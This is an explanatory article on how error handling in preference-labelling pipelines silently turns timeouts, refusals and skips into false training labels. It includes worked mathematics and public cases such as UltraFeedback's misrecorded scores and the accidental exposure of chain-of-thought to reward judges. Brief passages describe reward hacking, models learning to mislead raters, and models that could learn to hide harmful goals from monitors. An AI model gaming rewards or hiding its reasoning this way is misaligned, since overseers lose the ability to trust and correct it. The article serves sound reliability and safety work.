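# Silent label corruption from error handling in human feedback pipelines

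## Preference labels and the non-answers that get turned into them

Silent label corruption is a fault in the software that collects feedback for training AI models. Developers train language models partly on preference labels, which record that a person, or an AI model used in place of a person, judged one response to a prompt better than another. Some requests for a judgement produce none because the annotator skips the item, the AI model refuses it or the connection drops. If the software then fills the gap with a default value, it adds a preference that nobody expressed to the training data without raising an error, and the false label looks like the real ones.

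For example, a program might send a prompt and two responses to an AI judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a person) and allow thirty seconds for the answer. The server is overloaded, and the request times out. To keep one slow request from stopping a job of 100,000, an error handler catches the timeout and passes on an empty string. The program then checks whether the reply is the letter A. If it is, the program stores 0, for the first response; otherwise, it stores 1, for the second. An empty string is not the letter A, so the program records the second response as the winner in the dataset.

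TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, makes it possible for a failed comparison to become a preference label. According to an older version of its manual page, Hugging Face's *Judges*, a pairwise judge returns 0 or 1 to indicate the better response, or −1 if the underlying process failed, and the programmer calling it has to handle the −1. Code that checks only for 0 will count −1 as a win for the second response. So will code that uses the number to pick a response from a list, because position −1 in a Python list is the last item, which here is the second response.

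### From model to training run

To collect preference labels, a developer first samples several responses to one prompt from a model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators four to nine responses at a time and asked for a ranking. They converted each ranking into one label per pair of responses, which gives six labels for four responses and 36 for nine. If a ranking of nine fails in such a pipeline and the software saves the responses in display order, it creates 36 labels that reflect no human judgement.

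The annotator or AI judge is next asked a question, on a screen or in a prompt, and its design determines which answers are possible. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale that has no middle, so the annotator must lean one way. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. A skip has to be recorded somewhere, and a column that accepts only "first" and "second" has no value for it.

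The reply comes back as a click, a number or text, and a parser turns it into a verdict. Parsers differ in how they handle replies they cannot read. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for computer-checked mathematics, accepts a plain-text reply only if it consists entirely of one of two permitted words. It records anything else as a failure and does not infer a label from the explanation. The parser in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) is more lenient. It searches the text for any permitted label and, if it finds none, assigns "unknown", which the scoring step converts to 0.0, the same score as a real safety failure. This default is disclosed, but it would become silent if someone kept only the score and removed the "unknown" label.

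When a program sends items in batches, a missing reply can also cause other items in the batch to get the wrong labels. In *JudgeSense*, a study of how AI judges react to rewording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) got one batch back eight items short. They rejected it and sent it again, because the gap would have shifted every later label onto the wrong item.

When several annotators or judges label the same item, an aggregation step combines their labels, and a label caused by a judge's failure can become the final one. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often AI models decline biology questions, took the most common label among its judges and broke ties towards the more restrictive one, with "non_responsive" ranked as the most restrictive. Under this rule, if every judge gives a different label and one of them wrongly gives "non_responsive", that becomes the final label. In a supplementary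 run, one judge applied "non_responsive" to 58.1 per cent of its rows. Manual inspection found long technical answers in those rows, which showed that the judge had failed, not the models. The study dropped the label from its refusal count for that run.

The example record in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* stores a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text. It has no status field to show whether the comparison ended in a judgement, a tie, a skip or a failure. A record left by a timed-out request therefore has the same three fields as one based on ten minutes of expert reading. Some training runs don't use a stored file. In another example from the *TRL documentation*, the programmer passes an AI judge directly to the trainer, and its verdicts become labels while the model trains. Unless the developer logs these verdicts, nobody can inspect them afterwards.

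### Kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any outcome of a labelling request that is not a valid judgement. Types of non-answer differ in the information the collecting program has when it must record a result.

| Non-answer | What happens | What the program has in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The item never comes back | No row, or an empty cell |
| Skip | The annotator moves on without answering | A skip code or an empty cell |
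| Abstention | An annotator or judge deliberately declines to choose | Text such as "cannot say" |
| Refusal | The AI judge or its provider declines the content | A status flag, often with empty text |
| Timeout | No reply arrives within the limit | An exception, or whatever the error handler returns |
| Crash | The judge or automatic checker stops midway | An error code |
| Unreadable reply | Text arrives but the parser finds no verdict (a parse failure) | An essay on both responses, or broken formatting |
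| Empty reply | Correctly formatted output arrives with no content | Blank fields that pass a format check |

The failure in the last row is easy to overlook. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found AI judges returning well-formed JSON (a text format for structured data) that contained no usable information, and noted that such replies are harder to detect than parse failures.

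A tie is an answer, because an annotator who reports one has read both responses and judged them equally good. A timeout gives information only about a server, not about the responses. Software that stores ties and timeouts as 0.5, or discards them both, loses this distinction.

Pipelines also need to separate refusals from unreadable replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 requests to pick the more relevant of two passages from a medical corpus. It returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting refusals as malformed replies would put the judge's formatting failure rate at 41.7 per cent, but among the requests it attempted, the rate was 22.4 per cent. Providers also flag refusals in different words, so code that recognises only one provider's flag will count no refusals from the others.

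Bellibatlu and colleagues add that the lost verdicts are not missing at random, since sensitive topics are the most likely to draw a refusal. In statistics, missing not at random means that the chance of a non-answer depends on what the judgement would have been. How programmers treat the gaps can therefore greatly change a result. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one judge changed its verdict in 7.6 per cent of cases when parse failures were left out, and in 26.6 per cent when every parse failure was counted as a change.

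### Where a wrong label enters the mathematics

Most training on preferences rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of winning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that $y_1$ wins the comparison. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. A reward model, which learns to score responses from preference labels, has parameters $\phi$ that training adjusts to minimise

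$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the response on record as the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The label enters only through the choice of which text to call $y_w$, so a false label swaps the two.

Suppose the reward model already scores the better response 2 points higher, so it predicts an 88 per cent chance that this response will be preferred. The loss on that pair is 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the texts swapped. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88, in the opposite direction, for the false one. On a clear-cut pair like this, one false label affects training about as much as seven correct ones. If a developer then trains a language model against these scores, the error also affects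 responses that nobody labelled.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss has the same shape as the reward model's, but the score $s_\theta$ is now implicit in the language model's own probabilities:

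$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to that reference. The implicit score is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable.

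A false label again swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so training raises the probability of the response that should have lost. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from the label. At the first step, the model equals its frozen copy, so both implicit scores are zero and every pair has the same weight. Later, the model gets typical pairs right and their weight falls, while a false label that contradicts the general pattern keeps a high weight. This weighting is useful when the model is wrong, but it works the same way when the label is wrong.

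Group-relative reinforcement learning uses no pairs. The model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, each response $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and training raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus its group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if an automatic checker matches the response to the reference answer and "0 otherwise". Under this definition, a response can also get a 0 because the check crashed.

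Suppose the model writes eight correct solutions and the checker times out on one. Without the timeout, all eight rewards would be 1 and every advantage would be zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division still works, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) With the timeout, one reward becomes 0, so the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The seven solutions that passed get an advantage of +0.38 each, and the eighth, equally correct, gets −2.65. Training then pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer on a prompt that should have provided no learning signal. Some training methods discard groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does, but the false zero makes this group look mixed, so the filter keeps it. On a hard prompt, a timeout can instead remove a useful signal. If only one of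 eight solutions is correct and the checker times out on it, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from its success.

### Other reasons for a wrong label

Annotators often disagree in good faith. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, they agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a dataset with that much disagreement can still accurately record what each person thought. But the disagreement makes false labels harder to notice. Reward models in the same study predicted the preferences of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, so a developer expects a model's predictions to differ from more than a quarter of the labels, and a further one or two per cent will not stand out.

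Careless annotation is a different problem from faulty error handling. The annotator clicks without reading, and the software correctly records the click. Better instructions or different annotators can reduce carelessness. Lambert notes that teams expect to throw out more of the early batches from a data vendor because of quality problems, but none of these measures repairs an error handler.

In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses which labels to falsify in order to produce a particular effect. Nobody makes that choice when a pipeline fills in a default label after a failed request, but the false labels may still not be random. If requests fail more often for long responses, sensitive topics or one language, false labels will be more common there.

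Software can also misread a verdict that does exist. The parser behind *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did this when it reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The stored result can hide this error just as it can hide a timeout, but a misread reply can be parsed again, while a timeout leaves no reply to parse.

Reward hacking happens later, during training, when a model learns to exploit a flawed score. Ouyang and colleagues tried to limit this kind of over-optimisation against the reward model by penalising their model for drifting from its starting point. Reward hacking can happen without false labels, but a default result can create the flaw that the model exploits. For example, if a checker awards a pass whenever the tests time out, the model can earn reward by writing programs that never finish.

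### Why no error appears

If an error handler fills in a default label of 1, it looks the same as a 1 that a rater chose after careful reading. Converting the labels to chosen and rejected text then removes the number itself. Training code can check that both texts exist and that the loss is finite, but these checks pass with the texts in either order. An empty cell would have stopped the run, which is what programmers write defaults to avoid.

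A type check would not catch the error in the example code in Hugging Face's *Judges*. The code defines a toy judge that should prefer the shorter response but returns 0, the label for the first response, when the first is longer. The output is a list of valid integers, each the reverse of what the page describes.

A developer can't rely on a held-out test set either, because it usually comes from the same pipeline and contains the same defaults. A reward model that has learned to favour second responses will score well on test labels that favour them too. Averages can also hide missing scores. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the AI judge refused to score two of the six safety questions for every model it assessed. The average over the other four was correct, but the original report did not mention that two were missing.

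It is hard for outsiders to know how often any of this happens with human annotators. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of the companion course, Lambert calls the link from data to model behaviour largely unaudited. Nearly all the cases that outsiders can inspect therefore come from AI judges, automatic checkers and public datasets such as UltraFeedback, where a software fault put wrong scores into the published file.

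## Public cases and how each fault was found

The best-documented public case is UltraFeedback, a dataset in which some of the worst responses had the highest scores. In a second case, from 2019, an OpenAI model learned to produce the text its human raters liked least because of a reversed sign. In a third, an AI judge scored answers about a story it had not received. In a fourth, AI judges at Anthropic and OpenAI received reasoning text by mistake.

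None of these four cases is a confirmed instance of a default written in place of a non-answer. UltraFeedback comes closest, but GPT-4 had returned real judgements, which the stored file silently recorded wrongly. The other three are faults in neighbouring parts of the reward pipeline. None of the four involves a human annotator's skip or timeout being recorded as a preference, so they apply to human labelling only by analogy.

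### UltraFeedback: the lowest scores stored as high ones

To build the ULTRAFEEDBACK dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then assessed all 255,864 responses in two ways. Given all four responses to an instruction together, it rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate request for each response, it wrote a critique in the role of a tutor and gave an overall score, which is where the fault occurred.

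Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing training data, found the fault in UltraFeedback in November 2023 while preparing the dataset for its own model, Notus. Its staff sorted the records by score, read the highest-scoring responses first, and found that many were poor. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they saw harshly negative text next to a 10, the highest score. One of the team, dvsrepo (2023), went through a few hundred responses with a score of 10 and, based on the critiques, judged most of them useless. According to the GitHub post, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, responses that deserved 1 or less ended up with 10, 8.0 or 7.5.

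The post describes the symptom but does not identify the code responsible. The wrong values vary, which counts against a single fixed default. The variation is equally consistent with a parser that misread GPT-4's reply and a later step that rescaled the number.

The file was correctly formatted. A 10 is a valid score, and code that turns scores into pairs compares the numbers without reading the critiques. Argilla could find the fault only because Cui and colleagues had published the critiques and the four ratings along with the overall score. A dataset with only a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text would have contained no evidence that the 10 was wrong.

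#### How one wrong score becomes one wrong pair

Developers who train on UltraFeedback usually convert the four scores for each prompt into one preference label. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the conversion used for Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face. The response with the highest GPT-4 score becomes the chosen text, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected text.

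This rule is very sensitive to scores that are too high. Suppose four responses deserve 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the file stores the last score as 10. The worst response becomes the chosen text, and the pair is in the wrong order whichever opponent is drawn. A score that is too low does less damage. If the file stored the 8 as a 1, the chosen text would be the response that deserves a 7, and the pair would be in the wrong order only if the misrecorded response were drawn as its opponent, which happens one time in three.

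Choosing the maximum of four scores also makes the error rate higher among pairs than among individual scores. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 suspect records. If each contains one bad score, the errors affect 0.8 per cent of the dataset's scores but 3.1 per cent of its prompts, and therefore about 3.1 per cent of the pairs.

#### The sentiment filter and its own errors

The 64,000 critiques were too many to read by hand, so dvsrepo proposed running a sentiment classifier on the critique of each prompt's top-scoring response and looking for high scores paired with negative text. A colleague, plaguss, did this with a small DistilBERT model and put the results on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). About 1,800 records had a score of 10 and a sentiment below 0.3, and plaguss thought most of them needed correcting. Among records with scores from 8 up to just below 10,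 even those with a sentiment under 0.001 seemed mostly acceptable.

In the same thread, plaguss posted the correlation between score and sentiment for successively smaller sets of high-scoring records:

| Score cutoff | Records | Correlation of score with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,670 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 61,895 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 58,044 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 42,703 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 9,964 | −0.60 |

Higher scores should go with more positive critiques, and they loosely do across nearly the whole file. A developer who calculated only the first row would have seen a noisy but sensible relationship. The relationship reverses in the top 9,964 records because the 1,800 suspect records make up almost a fifth of that group.

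The classifier also misread critiques. When dvsrepo sorted the records with a score of 10 by sentiment, some near the positive end had unfavourable critiques. One critique said the model had not followed the instruction and had provided no output, but the classifier called it positive with a confidence of 0.99, possibly because the critique ends in polite advice. According to plaguss, many other records had the same problem. The filter missed some faulty records and flagged some that were not faulty, so the figure of 1,800 is only an estimate.

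That critique also shows that a chosen text could be a response with no output. If such a response has a stored score of 10, the Zephyr rule presents it to the training algorithm as the best of four.

#### The corrections and where the scores had already gone

dvsrepo's suggested correction was to divide the overall score of each suspect record by 10, which turns a 10 into a 1 and a 7.5 into 0.75. This works if the filter is right about every record. Where the filter is wrong, a response that earned its 10 drops to the bottom, and the correction creates the original error in reverse.

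For Notus, Argilla avoided the damaged field. It averaged each response's four ratings and used the response with the highest mean as the chosen text. According to the *notus-7b-v1* model card, Argilla also reported the bug to UltraFeedback's maintainers and told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, which ran an additional experiment to validate the new method. The original file was still being repaired when Notus came out.

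The new method changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts, but that share is not the error rate. The suspect records cover roughly 3 per cent of prompts, and most of the other changes must come from ordinary disagreement between two measures of quality. GPT-4 gave one measure with all four responses in view and the other to each response alone.

Argilla trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. The two models scored similarly. On AlpacaEval, which reports how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Notus won 91.42 per cent of the time and Zephyr 90.60. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. These results are weak evidence of how much the fault harmed Zephyr, because Argilla replaced half the chosen responses rather than only the few faulty ones.

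The fault may have affected the dataset's own evaluation. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model with the four ratings and another with the overall scores, adding the same outside datasets to both. On four sets of human preferences, the first averaged 71.0 per cent accuracy and the second 69.9, a gap too small to have made anyone look for a bug. Most of it came from one set, WebGPT, on which the models scored 65.2 and 62.0. Cui and colleagues offer two explanations, that separate ratings are more precise than one overall number and that GPT-4 is more consistent when it sees all four responses at once. If the second model learned from uncorrected scores, the fault is a third possible explanation.

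The Zephyr team had trained on the faulty scores before Argilla looked at them, and other developers kept using pairs built by the same rule. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) says that the paired version of UltraFeedback uses the response with the highest overall score as the chosen text. Its experiments relabelled the pairs with PairRM, a model that compares two responses. Relabelling can correct a reversed pair, but the overall score still determined which response entered the pair. *Helpful or Safe?*, a more recent study of these labels, still calls the paired version widely used.

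*MAPES* (2026) removed pairs with missing ratings and pairs whose chosen response had a lower value score than the rejected one. This filter should catch many of the responses wrongly marked as chosen, since a response with a scathing critique is likely to have poor ratings too. Correcting the source file does not change copies that people made earlier, so developers who use an old copy without such a filter still have the faulty labels unless someone has rebuilt it.

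### The 2019 sign flip

In OpenAI's case, the labels were correct and the mistake came later in the pipeline. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model trained on human choices to teach GPT-2 to continue a text in a particular style, such as a positive one. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

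A reversed reward would normally ruin a model in an obvious way. Training of this kind maximises a total of roughly this form:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, as before, KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If a bug negates the whole expression, training maximises $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the model for low scores and for drifting away from natural language, so its output becomes gibberish.

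The same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper's account is brief, but it is consistent if the penalty changed sign twice, once by itself and once as part of the total. In that case, training maximises $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The penalty still keeps the language fluent, while the reward term pushes the model towards the text that people would rate lowest.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which the reward had the wrong sign. Human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The code raised no error because the reward was still a number, and the optimiser was successfully increasing it. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and saw the result only when the run had ended.

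Anyone who read a single sample would have recognised this fault. UltraFeedback's was harder to notice from outside because it affected only about 3 per cent of the pairs, and a model trained on 97 per cent sound data still produces reasonable text. A total reversal does more damage but is much easier to find if someone checks the samples before the run finishes. OpenAI suggested adapting Toyota's Andon cord so that any labeller could stop a training run that seemed to be going wrong.

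The same post also describes a problem with human data, which is closer to the subject of mishandled non-answers. For its summarisation tasks, OpenAI collected labels while the model trained. Judgements from Scale, the company that supplied the labellers, typically came back about 30 minutes after a sample was generated. Checking quality at that speed was difficult, and the team often discovered a drop in data quality only after a run had finished. The post does not give the causes, which could have included a badly handled skip or timeout, careless work or unclear instructions. OpenAI's remedy was to alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it, which leaves time to inspect the batch.

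### A judge without the story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, researchers reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. They presented this as an unintended effect of ordinary training. Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, with Micah Carroll advising, set out to build on the work and ended up disputing it in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

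One of the paper's tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The model in training received a story, a question and two possible answers, and had to pick an answer and argue for it. A reward model then scored the result. The code gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the argument, but left out the story, so the reward model could assess whether an argument sounded convincing but could not check whether it was true.

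The model in training also often lacked the information it needed, because the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model, Llama 2, could take 4,096. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86 to 88 per cent of the examples.

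Neither fault could trigger an error, because a shortened story is still valid text and a reward model returns a number for any input. The judge had no way to abstain, so the pipeline recorded an ordinary score even when the judge lacked the information to assess correctness. In that respect the case is more like a default than the sign flip is, although no request failed. The training curves didn't raise suspicion either, since the reward rose as expected and falling accuracy was the effect the paper set out to show.

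A strange pattern in the answers led the investigators to the fault. In run after run, the trained model chose the same letter, A in some runs and B in others, about 98 per cent of the time. The investigators then tested the published model that served as the starting point for this training, and it already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time. That bias prompted them to read the code line by line. When neither the model nor the judge can determine the right answer, the model loses nothing by always giving the same letter, because the judge has no basis for rejecting it.

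The original authors replied that they had limited the judge's information deliberately. The first author said that human judges in earlier research on debate between models had not read the whole story either. The ICLR Blogposts critique argues that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. The second objection is strong, because a limit that changes what the reward measures belongs in the description of the experiment even if it is deliberate.

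To repair the set-up, the investigators gave both the judge and the model enough of the story, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

The investigators then reintroduced the fault that left some stories missing and others shortened, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This result does not fit well with the critique's summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing information. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have contributed, but the investigators did not test them separately.

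The repair covers only one of the paper's settings, which uses a general-purpose reward model, and the investigators did not repeat the experiments with human judges. Each run needed about eight A100 GPUs for three days, which limited what they could try. They found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the paper's programming task, but did not retrain a model to measure the effect.

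### Reasoning text in the judge's input

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the opposite mistake of giving their judges too much text. The judges had received the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many current models write out before they answer. Developers who want to use that reasoning to spot bad intentions try to keep it from the judges that set the reward, because otherwise a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and stop revealing what it is doing.

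Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the Anthropic incidents. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

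These rewards were real scores, not defaults. The code passed the wrong fields to the judge, and a judge will score a transcript whether or not it contains an extra passage.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It says that these errors pose no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic checks its training environments for faulty rewards before using them. The checks caught many problems and missed others, and the company has not measured how effective they are.

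Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that the larger error would have taken little effort to find. It estimates that someone who read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward calculation would probably have noticed it. If 8 per cent of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would still have to know that reasoning text did not belong in that input. The same check would have caught the earlier error less than 1 per cent of the time.

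OpenAI found its own case by building a system to detect when judges had access to reasoning text and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected judge scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI then looked for harm from this. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the judge's scores. A measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

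The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is about rare effects. For example, a judge might mark a model down only when it mentioned a harmful goal, which might happen in one affected trajectory in a thousand. The average score would hardly change, but over a very large training run the model might learn not to mention such goals. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

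## Recording ties, skips and abstentions from human annotators

Annotators who see no difference between two responses, or cannot assess them, can report this only if the labelling screen has a button for it. Otherwise, they have to pick a winner. A screen can also submit a default answer to a question the annotator never touched. In both cases, the dataset gains a preference label that does not reflect a human preference. No well-documented public case shows a screen default causing this, but several projects describe their screens and storage rules in enough detail to show where it could happen.

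### Separate buttons for "tie" and "cannot judge"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on learning from human comparisons, distinguished ties from abstentions. Contractors compared pairs of very short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". In a pendulum-balancing task, they could expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen.

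Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as two clips and two weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. The winner got a weight of 1 and the loser 0, while a tie gave each clip ½. The loss for one comparison was

$$-\mu(1)\log P - \mu(2)\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that clip 1 wins. For a tie, this loss is lowest at $P = ½$, so training pulls the two scores together. A "can't tell" did not enter the database and had no effect on training. That is the right treatment for the loss, but anyone working from the database alone cannot count the abstentions or see which clips caused them. A status field would keep that information.

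In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, annotators had to pick one of two responses and then grade how much better it was. The lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", did not distinguish annotators who compared both responses carefully and found them nearly equal from those who could not judge them at all. Meta's loss function required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was clearer, but it required no extra gap for the lowest grade, so the reward model was trained on an "unsure" choice as if it were an ordinary win.

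The reward models could barely predict the "negligibly better / unsure" labels. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 54.7 per cent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50, compared with 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" pairs. Annotators may have had real preferences too faint for the model to learn, or they may have had no view and clicked anyway. The labels can't separate these cases because both received the same grade.

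Meta later filtered out pairs with similar responses before reward modelling, according to the Llama 3 report as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models. For DPO, Meta kept only the pairs that annotators had graded "better" or "significantly better".

NVIDIA's more recent human datasets also have no tie option. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators choose a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA left out the tie to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence" and make annotators look harder for differences. The only other option is "Neither response is valid", which is recorded as −100. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 samples.

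NVIDIA excludes the −100 votes, and a team that copies the scale has to exclude them too. Code that checks only the sign will count −100 as a win for Response 1. Code that averages votes of 2, 3 and −100 will get −31.7, an overwhelming win for Response 1, even though both annotators who made a choice preferred Response 2.

### "Both are bad" is a different answer from a tie

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing anonymous models, can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote means that neither answer is acceptable. It doesn't show which one is better, so storing it as 0.5 would record the answers as equal when the voter never said they were.

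Votes for "tie" and "both are bad" also behave differently over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change. "Both are bad" made up 17.1 per cent of votes on average and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, while the share of ties stayed level. If the site had stored both as ties, unchanged models would have appeared to become harder to tell apart.

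The log also begins on 24 April 2023, five days before Arena added the "both are bad" button. Voters couldn't choose that option in those first days, whatever they thought of the answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu start their analysis on 1 May. A pipeline should store the version of the screen with each label so that analysts can tell which options the annotator had.

Some current projects still merge ties with "both are bad" votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare models that AI agents had trained, and accepted 1,003 decisive votes, 159 ties and 129 "both are bad" votes. Their rating formula counts both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win. They then gave the votes to the agents for further training, where the difference matters more because two good answers and two bad ones call for different corrections.

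A statistical model can use the extra information. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, set the probability of a "both bad" vote at

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}$$

where $\varphi$ is the exponential of a model's score. Two models with $\varphi = 1$ get this vote a third of the time, and two with $\varphi = 4$ get it a ninth of the time. The votes therefore raise or lower both scores together, which a plain comparison cannot do.

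### What an untouched screen sends

Lambert calls the design of these interfaces more of an art than a science, because the effect of subtle changes on users is not well studied. It is easier to say what a standard web form sends when the annotator does nothing:

| Control | Value sent if untouched | How the record reads |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons with none selected | None | Missing |
| Buttons with one preselected | The preselected answer | A preference |
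| Drop-down list with no blank entry | The first entry | Usually a preference |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 50 | A tie |
| Slider from 1 to 8 in whole steps | 5 | A slight preference for the second response |
| Tick box for "cannot judge" | None | The annotator could judge |

A slider numbered 1 to 8 has no middle step, but browsers start a slider at its midpoint by default. They round the midpoint, 4.5, up to 5, so a slider the annotator never touched is recorded as a 5. Marking the question as required does not prevent this, because a slider always has a value. The screen should hide the handle until the annotator clicks on the scale, and the software should store whether they clicked.

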